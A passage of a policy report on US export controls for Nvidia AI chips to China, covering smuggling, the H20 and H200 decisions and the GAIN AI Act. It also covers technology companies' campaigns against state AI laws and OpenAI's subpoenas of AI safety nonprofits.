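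Hong Kong Customs (2023) reported that officers stopped a car leaving Hong Kong in April 2023 and found 70 computer display cards, along with 280 kilograms of lobsters in the boot. The goods were worth about HK$600,000 (US$76,500) in total. The cards appear to have been Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model with four gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*. The article suggested that the motive was to avoid tax, since mainland China taxes sales at up to 13 per cent and Hong Kong does not tax them. Anthropic was therefore wrong to present the two cases as ways around American export controls.

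Nvidia's reply was misleading in a different way, because it made large-scale smuggling sound fanciful. In 2024 The Information described a Chinese appliance company that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia had the buyer set up a shell company there to hide its identity. Gregory Allen, the former Defense Department official, told a House committee in 2025 that The Information's reporters had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. He also cited the outlet's finding that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers to fool inspectors. Most of this evidence comes from one outlet's interviews with smugglers, who may exaggerate.

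Court cases have since supplied firmer evidence of smuggling. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million in funding from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors allege that workers for another man in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN". Prosecutors in a separate case accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, including $510 million that reached China in April and May 2025. No court has yet tested those charges. The alleged shipments were under way when Nvidia issued its "tall tales" statement.

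Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the two estimates are not independent. It also counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations, but courts have tested few of these and some of the chips may never have reached China.

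### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits, so it could sell the chip to China without a licence until April 2025. On 9 April the government told the company that it now needed one because the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China, according to a filing by NVIDIA (2025). Five days later officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, argued that the Chinese company Tencent had already put H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of existing rules on supercomputers.

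Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold H20 chips and purchase commitments, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion. H20 sales in the same quarter were $4.6 billion. Nvidia's total revenue still rose 69 per cent from a year earlier to $44.1 billion, as NVIDIA (2025) reported in May.

Huang warned members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in person that the industry was losing the Chinese market and that the Diffusion Rule would force it to "retreat from the rest of the world". He also argued that Huawei was quickly building AI data centres in other countries. That appears to conflict with the Biden officials' view in January that Huawei had built none abroad with its advanced chips.

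In July Huang met Trump, and Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant H20 licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the sales as part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). China dominates the supply of these minerals, which are used in magnets, cars and weapons. Lutnick also told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Neither reason addressed the supercomputer risk that officials had cited three months earlier.

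In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chip sales in China in return for export licences. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. The arrangement raised the same legal question about licence fees as the later 25 per cent charge on the H200. It was also hard to defend as security policy, because a payment to the Treasury would not reduce the harm if the chips strengthened the Chinese military, and there was no security reason to require a licence if they were harmless. Nvidia told investors late that month that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment.

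### The security experts' letter

On 28 July, twenty national security and policy specialists wrote to Lutnick asking him to restore the ban (*Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*). They included Carson; Pottinger; Oren Cass; David Feith, who had served on the National Security Council; and Stewart Baker, a former assistant secretary of homeland security. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, organised the letter, and Cass founded American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy.

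The letter argued first that the H20 was more useful than its place in Nvidia's range suggested. It was better than the barred H100 at inference, according to a summary by the Telecoms Chamber. When a language model writes, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word, so memory speed often limits how fast it can write. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, but the H100 does arithmetic several times faster, so it is much better for training large models.

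According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, the signatories also believed that advanced AI developed in China would "undoubtedly" support the country's armed forces. They argued that sales to China would leave fewer chips for American developers. They also warned that the decision could set a precedent, leading China and the 24 other countries that needed licences for the H20 to demand further concessions. The Hill reported that they called the decision a "strategic misstep".

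Members of Congress from both parties made similar objections. The Republican John Moolenaar wrote on 18 July that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, especially in its memory (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). Five senior Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, expressed "grave concern" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). Another Democrat, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, compared the sales to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material (Slotkin, 2025). Her comparison was overstated, since nuclear material has few uses outside weapons and power stations, while companies use H20s mostly for commercial services.

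### The case for selling

Nvidia argues that if Chinese companies can't buy its AI chips, they will buy from Huawei, which can use the income and its customers' complaints to improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a December 2026 opinion article mostly critical of Nvidia, called Huawei's protected home market the strongest argument against the export-control hawks.

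Developers use a set of tools called CUDA to write AI programs for Nvidia chips, and moving a program to another maker's chips takes work. Huang has stressed that half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that most of the leading open models come from there. On this view, if those researchers write for Huawei's chips, their models will run best on those chips, and customers in other countries will have a reason to buy Huawei too. Selling China a chip somewhat below the best would keep its developers dependent on an American supplier.

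Supporters of sales also argue that the revenue pays for research. In August 2025 Huang estimated that China would be a $50 billion market for Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products, and that the market would grow by about 50% a year, according to The Information. Supporters also argue that smuggling is evidence that chips get past the existing controls, but not that tighter controls would stop them.

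### The case against selling

Opponents of selling chips to China argue that the country has skilled researchers, plenty of electricity and large technology companies, but too few advanced chips. Anthropic pointed out that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had named chip restrictions as their main constraint. It predicted that by 2027 training on older chips could cost ten times as much as training on the newest American ones. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told senators in December 2025 that Chinese laboratories were making up for the shortage by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chhabra (2025) described this as a way to "freeload" on American investment.

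The argument then depends on whether Huawei has spare capacity. If it does, an Nvidia chip sold to China may simply replace a Huawei chip. Opponents of the sales believe Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so each Nvidia chip adds to China's total. They also say any increase will help the military because the Chinese government can call on private companies.

Supporters of export controls also reject the argument that sales would make China dependent on American chips. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips", because Beijing intends to build its own industry whatever Washington does. In his view, sales only help China while it builds that industry. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's strategy to that of a drug dealer, according to The Korea Times.

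### Is computing power really scarce in China?

Black-market prices are the best evidence of a shortage. Chinese buyers have paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of barred chips in China in the three months after the H20 ban. This evidence supports both the claim that China lacks computing power and Nvidia's complaint that bans create customers for smugglers. Epoch AI noted that black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the H20 restriction.

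The quality of Chinese models is weaker evidence, because opponents of sales credit the controls when the models fall behind, and when the models keep up they blame smuggling, distillation and the use of foreign data centres, as Anthropic did in a 2026 policy paper. Those explanations may be right, but they make it hard to measure the effect of the controls from the models alone.

Legal H20 sales added noticeably to China's supply of AI chips. Between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 ban, China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. That was nearly a fifth of the roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply China had obtained by legal purchase or domestic production by the end of 2025. This share probably understates the H20's value for inference, because Epoch AI compares chips by arithmetic speed and the H20's advantage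 is its memory.

### Can Huawei fill the gap?

In June 2025 Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them to companies in China. In 2026 Anthropic cited an estimate that put Huawei's total computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's that year and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors stay short of chips, so it has a reason to prefer low estimates. The percentage could fall even if Huawei makes more chips, as long as Nvidia's output grows faster. Nvidia also supplies the whole world, so Huawei could meet a larger share of Chinese demand than these percentages suggest.

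Even so, these figures count against the claim that Huawei can quickly replace Nvidia in China. Huawei also can't easily use extra income to expand, because of controls on chipmaking machines and fast memory. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. Chinese programmers who have to use Huawei chips will improve the software for them, and that experience will still be useful when China's factories catch up. Production figures for 2025 and 2026 can't show how much this matters.

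### Does China want the chips?

Beijing's behaviour weakens the dependence argument. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter of the ban. Beijing later restricted some H200 purchases too.

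This suggests that Amodei was right that China would pursue independence regardless. But it also fits Nvidia's claim that sales would hurt Huawei, since Beijing would have less reason to keep Nvidia out if Nvidia's chips didn't threaten Chinese manufacturers. Washington can't create dependence by issuing licences if Beijing decides how many chips its companies may buy. China can import enough chips to cover its shortages while reserving part of the market for Huawei. It would then get the benefit that opponents of the sales fear, without giving the United States the influence that Nvidia promises.

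Nvidia has described its share of the Chinese market as "practically zero", while the research firm IDC put it at 34 per cent for early 2026. The figures may measure different things, since Nvidia's share of new sales of the most advanced chips would differ from its share of all AI chips that reach Chinese customers. Its $2.4 billion of sales in China in the three months to October 2026 suggest that its business there has shrunk greatly but not disappeared. The difference matters because Nvidia's case for looser rules depends partly on the claim that it has already lost the market to Huawei because of the existing ones.

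### Research money and military use

Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development in its financial year to January 2025, less than a third of its revenue in the quarter when it took the H20 loss. Analysts expected sales of $206 billion the following year, even with its China business uncertain. Another $50 billion in sales would benefit shareholders, but Nvidia could afford its research without it.

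The public evidence of military use is weaker than the letters to Lutnick suggest. The government's April notice cited a risk that the chips would reach a supercomputer, but no proof that they had reached the armed forces. Allen's later claim about chips at military research organisations suggests that those organisations had access to them, but doesn't show how much they rely on them. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. If that is true, it also weakens his argument about Chinese dependence, since Chinese companies and their regulators have the same reason to avoid relying on Nvidia.

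## Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act, September–December 2025

After President Trump let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, export-control proponents needed a way to limit those sales without openly opposing him. On 2 September 2025 Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act) as an amendment to the defence bill. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for the measure, saw it as a way for Congress to regain some control over exports "without going against the president's H20 policy", according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025).

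### Which chips the bill covered

The amendment (Congressional Record, 2025) measured chips partly by total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. It covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. It also covered any chip that could read its memory at 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, exchange at least 1,100 gigabytes a second with other chips, or reach at least 1,700 for the two combined. Nvidia's H20 was covered because it exceeded the memory threshold.

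The GAIN AI Act included a "sense of Congress", a statement of policy without legal force, that urged the Commerce Department to deny export licences for chips scoring 4,800 or more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'* overstated this provision, reporting that the bill would bar such chips outright from restricted countries.

The requirement to put US buyers first applied to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and to countries hosting or planning to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. A separate clause required an ordinary licence for shipments of covered chips to any country not on any of three official lists of trading partners.

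### How one Chinese order would have worked

Under the GAIN AI Act, if a Chinese internet company had wanted 10,000 H20s, Nvidia would have had to post the price and quantity where American buyers could see them. The Commerce Department would have built an online portal for these notices. For at least 15 business days, American companies, universities and other buyers could have asked for some or all of the chips at the same price. If a start-up had taken 2,000 and a university 500, the Chinese company could still have sought the remaining 7,500.

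Nvidia would then have applied for a licence and certified that it had made this offer. It would also have had to certify that no American requests for the H20 or a "comparable" chip were waiting, and that it did not foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production for Americans. Nvidia could not have given the Chinese company better prices or terms than it gave American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to refuse any application without the certificate, and could still have refused one that included it.

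The backlog condition was much stricter than the offer. Even if no American wanted an H20, Nvidia might have been unable to sell any of the 10,000 while an American start-up was waiting for H100s. Depending on whether BIS considered the two chips comparable, the bill could have caused a minor delay or come close to a ban.

Banks introduced a revised version as a separate bill on 6 November. U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) limited the definition of a backlog to documented requests that the seller could not fill within "commercially standard" delivery times. It counted a chip as comparable if it depended on a substantially similar production process or supply. A company deciding whether a sale might cause a backlog over the next 12 months would have had to consider what it had told its investors.

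The revised bill would also have let American cloud companies that BIS designated as "trusted" send chips to their own data centres in most countries without certain existing licences, provided they kept most of their computing power in the United States. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could have benefited from this as well as from priority over Chinese buyers.

### "Doomer science fiction"

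Within days of the amendment, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries and that the bill was trying to solve "a problem that does not exist". The company also called the bill "just another variation of the AI Diffusion Rule", the Biden-era limits that the Trump administration had abandoned in May.

Nvidia's next statement went further, calling the Diffusion Rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" and accusing "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" of trying to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. The "doomer" remark was about the Biden rule, but Nvidia had already told reporters that Banks's bill was the same policy under another name.

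On 9 September, Tripp Mickle and Cade Metz of The New York Times (2025) reported that Nvidia was portraying a Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by AI doomers. The campaign shocked Republicans who supported the proposal and puzzled people in Washington who had never followed Silicon Valley's dispute between doomers and accelerationists.

The bill's stated concern was that Americans were waiting for chips while companies sold them to countries under arms embargoes. It did not mention AI catastrophe. Biden's officials had likewise defended the Diffusion Rule mainly as a way to stop China getting chips through third countries. By talking about doomers, Nvidia turned a dispute about China and delivery times into one about whether AI might destroy humanity. Senators who wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military now had to explain why they sided with people who feared that outcome.

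The label was also partisan, because people in Washington associated it with effective altruism and with Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's best-known funder and a major donor to Democrats. On Nvidia's account, Republicans who supported the act would be helping their opponents' donors and reviving a Biden policy.

Some of this was accurate. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation is a former Democratic congressman, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm also supported the bill. But Banks is a Trump ally, and the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick became cosponsors. In its statements, Nvidia gave no evidence that safety groups had written the bill or that Banks was acting for them.

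The comparison with the Diffusion Rule also had some basis at first, because the September text required licences for exports to many countries besides China. But it set no national limits on imports, and the November version dropped the wider requirement. Nvidia had also complained that the bill would affect any industry that used "mainstream computing chips". The September text did not explicitly exempt chips made for uses outside data centres, but the November version covered only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

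### How supporters replied

Banks answered the partisan charge on *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment" and said he didn't know how anybody could oppose it. Nvidia's label did not easily fit Bannon. At a conference of national conservatives the same month, he called AI "a bottomless pit" with dangers that nobody understood. Fear of AI was therefore not confined to Democrats and their donors, and Nvidia could not have won over everyone on the right by mocking it.

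On 9 September, Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass replied with evidence of a chip shortage in the letter to senators that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. They noted that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and quoted Huang telling investors in August that H100s and H200s were sold out.

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes Huang's remark as beginning with "The buzz is", context that the letter left out. Nvidia later distinguished between selling its chips and cloud companies renting them out. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, thought the long waits might be normal for such orders. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), disagreed, arguing that since 2022 Nvidia had always had more willing customers than chips, so any it sold to China would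 have left fewer for other buyers.

Nvidia also claimed that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its supply of other products. That was plausible for the H20s left in stock after the April ban, but less plausible for new ones. Carson and Cass pointed out that the H20 needed the same scarce memory and packaging as the chips Americans were buying. But they did not identify in their letter an American order that a Chinese sale had delayed.

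The best argument from the Act's supporters applied even if there was no shortage. If chips were as plentiful as Nvidia claimed, the company could have met American demand, signed the certificate and sold the rest to China. That is mostly right, although Nvidia would still have faced a three-week wait, more paperwork and possible penalties for a false certificate. It could reasonably object to those burdens, but they would not have closed the Chinese market.

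Few AI companies joined the debate early on, and by October none of the leading developers had published a formal position on the bill. MacKenzie suggested they feared Nvidia would "move you to the back of the line" for chips. He offered no example of Nvidia doing so, and Microsoft and Amazon later supported the bill.

### Objections that did not depend on the label

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, made a more careful case against the bill in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. He called it protectionism because it rationed chips by the customer's nationality, not by the danger they posed. The objection is sound, because if Americans had all the chips they wanted, the bill would not have stopped the rest from reaching China, however useful they were to its military. BIS might still have refused a licence, but it could already do that. Banks favoured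 direct limits on exports, and the priority rule was partly a substitute for them.

Howell was less persuasive on the shortage. He relied on Nvidia's own assurance and on a July remark by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Howell also warned that licence paperwork would slow deliveries to American customers, which seems unlikely, since the bill required no licence for sales within the United States.

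Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), published on 3 December, criticised the revised text's backlog test as too vague, because regulators could dispute what counted as a standard delivery time and could blame a company afterwards for a shortage it had not foreseen. This was the strongest objection to the drafting, since a delay at a factory in Taiwan could create a backlog that Nvidia had no power to prevent. The bill required BIS to write guidance on such questions, which might have helped, but Congress would have been voting before anyone knew how strict the test was.

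Brookings also expected the right of first refusal to lower prices, because Chinese buyers would know that an American could take their chips at the last moment, and foreign chipmakers could use the published details in their own negotiations. The September text required sellers to publish prices, but the November bill said companies need not reveal prices, contract terms or customers' names, so foreign rivals would have learned much less. Buyers could still have offered less because they might lose the deal, but Nvidia would have had little reason to accept a low price while other customers were waiting.

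Foreign chipmakers would have gained more if Nvidia had left China altogether, as Brookings feared, but Huawei was unlikely to replace Nvidia quickly because its output was limited.

Brookings also argued that electricity was a tighter limit than chips, quoting executives at Amazon and Microsoft. Their remarks are evidence against a general chip shortage, but they concerned two of Nvidia's largest customers, not the start-ups and universities that the bill's sponsors cited. Both companies donate to Brookings and supported the bill it criticised.

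### From the Senate to the final defence bill

By late September the White House opposed the measure, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was urging Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October with the measure still in it. The House version had nothing similar, so House and Senate negotiators had to decide whether to keep the provision.

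Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation (*Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*) that Nvidia was spending "literally millions of dollars" against the bill, and he raised the campaign with Huang again a year later. On 31 October, John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a version in the House. On 20 November, Bloomberg's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials were now lobbying members of Congress against the bill.

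On 3 December, when negotiators had nearly finished, Huang met privately in Washington with Trump and then with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Brown (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, quoted him as saying that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", which was close to the bill's aim. He also told reporters that China would not accept weakened chips, so Nvidia should be able to offer "the most competitive chips we can".

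Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota called the meeting healthy. John Kennedy of Louisiana, another Republican on the committee, did not attend because he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on sales to China. The organisers had excluded Warren and the other Democrats, and Warren wanted Huang to testify in public. Huang told reporters that the bill was "even more detrimental" than the Diffusion Rule and that lawmakers were "wise" to back away from it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

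Negotiators left the provision out. *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story published in Transport Topics, called the result a major win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon.

### The H200 approval

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the government received 25 per cent. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best line of AI chips, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Trump had earlier been open to selling a weakened Blackwell, but senior cabinet members objected.

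The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule allowed case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The GAIN AI Act's statement of policy had urged officials to deny licences for any chip with a score of 4,800 or more.

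Even so, the rule's conditions resembled the bill's. Besides meeting the condition on production capacity, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay existing or new American orders, "taking into account normal lead times". That phrase is as open to dispute as the backlog test that Brookings criticised. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, a limit the bill did not contain.

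However, the rule did not give American buyers the right to claim a chip before it left for China. An exporter who fails to certify faces a presumption of denial instead of the automatic refusal in the bill. Banks claimed partial credit in March 2026, saying the Commerce Department had "incorporated much of GAIN AI" into the rule, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race* (2026). He still wanted Congress to write the conditions into law, since BIS can change its own rules.

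Other export-control proponents thought the conditions did not address the main problem. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, said that the United States "cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China", though he did not name the H200. Matt Pottinger called the administration's claim that sales would discourage Chinese chipmakers a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

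### What explains Nvidia's win

Despite the doomer campaign, the Senate passed the defence bill with the provision in it a month after Nvidia's statements, and by November the GAIN AI Act had three sponsors from each party. The label may have helped Nvidia with some Republicans in private, but the most powerful opponents gave other reasons. Sacks made Nvidia's commercial arguments that China was relying less on American chips and that strict controls would help Huawei.

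White House opposition explains the removal better. It was public before the Senate vote and grew as the negotiations approached. The House bill had no matching provision, which made removal easier but cannot be the whole explanation. A separate measure to limit American investment in Chinese technology was also only in the Senate version, and *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that sources expected that measure to survive.

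Republicans were also reluctant to confront the president. Banks's spokesperson told Axios that the senator "trusts the president's judgment" on China. Democrats had wanted Huang to testify about the H20 deal, but Warren's office said no Republican would join them.

Huang's meetings on 3 December could not have caused this opposition, which was already more than two months old. He could have influenced it earlier, since he lobbied Trump over the H20 at Mar-a-Lago in the spring and met him again in July. But Sacks may have reached the same view without Nvidia's help, and the public evidence doesn't show which happened.

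Access is more closely linked to the H200 approval. Five days after Huang told reporters that China would not accept weakened chips, Nvidia had permission to sell China a chip that it also sold to Americans. But Trump's advisers had discussed the decision for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), so the meeting cannot be its only cause.

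In a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, seven Democratic senators accused the Commerce Department of handing out favours to the chief executives who were best at "wooing President Trump" (*Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration’s Decision*). According to The Business Times, Representative Gregory Meeks later pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he said came months before the approval. The timing does not show that the gift bought the decision, and the administration had been loosening controls on Nvidia's sales to China since July.

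## Pressure on safety groups and their funders, 2025–2026

### The ban on state AI laws

While Nvidia lobbied over chips, other technology companies tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Congress had passed no comparable rules, so the ban would have left most AI developers with very few. Hardly anyone noticed it until the House had passed the package. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the package, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

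The companies wanted one set of rules instead of fifty. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to shield developers from state laws, and the Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Ted Cruz of Texas was its main champion there. Budget packages need only a simple majority, but senators can strike provisions with no real effect on federal money, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025).

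Opposition to the ban ranged from Steve Bannon to Ed Markey, a left-wing Democratic senator from Massachusetts, and included union leaders and religious conservatives, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, sent Congress a letter of protest that 16 other governors signed. Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation joined in, but many of their allies opposed the ban for other reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared that it would undo a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed, and the legislature would not meet again for two years.

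Three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, rebelled. Cruz then offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted certain child safety laws. According to The Verge, Bannon was ready to drop the matter until Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, told him the compromise was worse than the original. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed an amendment removing the ban, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025.

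The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Still, the vote was a heavy defeat for the industry, and the "doomer" label does little to explain it, since most of the Republicans who fought the ban talked about children and states' rights.

### The executive order of December 2025

In November the White House and House Republicans tried again to preempt state laws, and the same alliance formed against them, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, spent $10 million on advertisements for preemption. Its head, Nathan Leamer, was reportedly at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed the idea in public, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its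 money to the consultancy*. The visit may not have changed anything, since David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, already wanted to limit state laws. House leaders hoped to put preemption in the defence bill but dropped the plan in early December, during the same negotiations that removed the GAIN AI Act.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce, an argument Andreessen Horowitz had made against California's bills. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. It also asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a federal law overriding state ones,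 with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

The order had the same aim as the ban but was much weaker. A president cannot cancel a state law, so California's SB 53 stayed in force unless a court struck it down or Congress overrode it. The order could still discourage a poor state from passing a law that might cost it federal money.

In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered safety advocates a concession in their nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and override many other state AI laws, according to the policy writer Anton Leicht.

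### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the weeks after the Senate vote, OpenAI began demanding documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. At least seven received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

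OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, in early August, and also subpoenaed its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin had moved to Encode from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and was working on SB 53. OpenAI wanted documents about any role Musk had in founding or funding Encode. Calvin said that it also wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the papers to his home. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, had to produce its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder.

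According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company found it suspicious that several groups had opposed its conversion to a more conventional business after Musk sued. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon called delivery by a sheriff's deputy routine and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, described the aim more broadly as exposing conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

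OpenAI could reasonably ask who funded Encode's work to learn whether Musk was behind its brief, but a list of donors would have answered that question. Messages to legislators about a safety bill had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had broken promises to Musk. The other subpoenas were even harder to justify, because many of the recipients had filed nothing in the lawsuit. The San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grant-making charity, received one after organising a petition that asked California's attorney general to stop the restructuring.

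Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, joked that if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". He withheld most of the documents OpenAI subpoenaed. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that in August the judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's plans said the court was reconsidering, after seeing how much the company was trying to obtain. Johnston then looked for legal insurance, and every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute. Going without insurance can harm a small group more than the subpoena does, and Johnston regarded the refusals as another way of restricting speech.

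Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was among the critics. He wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He did not want the company to become a power that people feared.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 despite the subpoenas. OpenAI replied publicly in October but offered no evidence that Musk had funded Encode or The Midas Project. Musk lost the lawsuit in May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

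### Sacks against Anthropic

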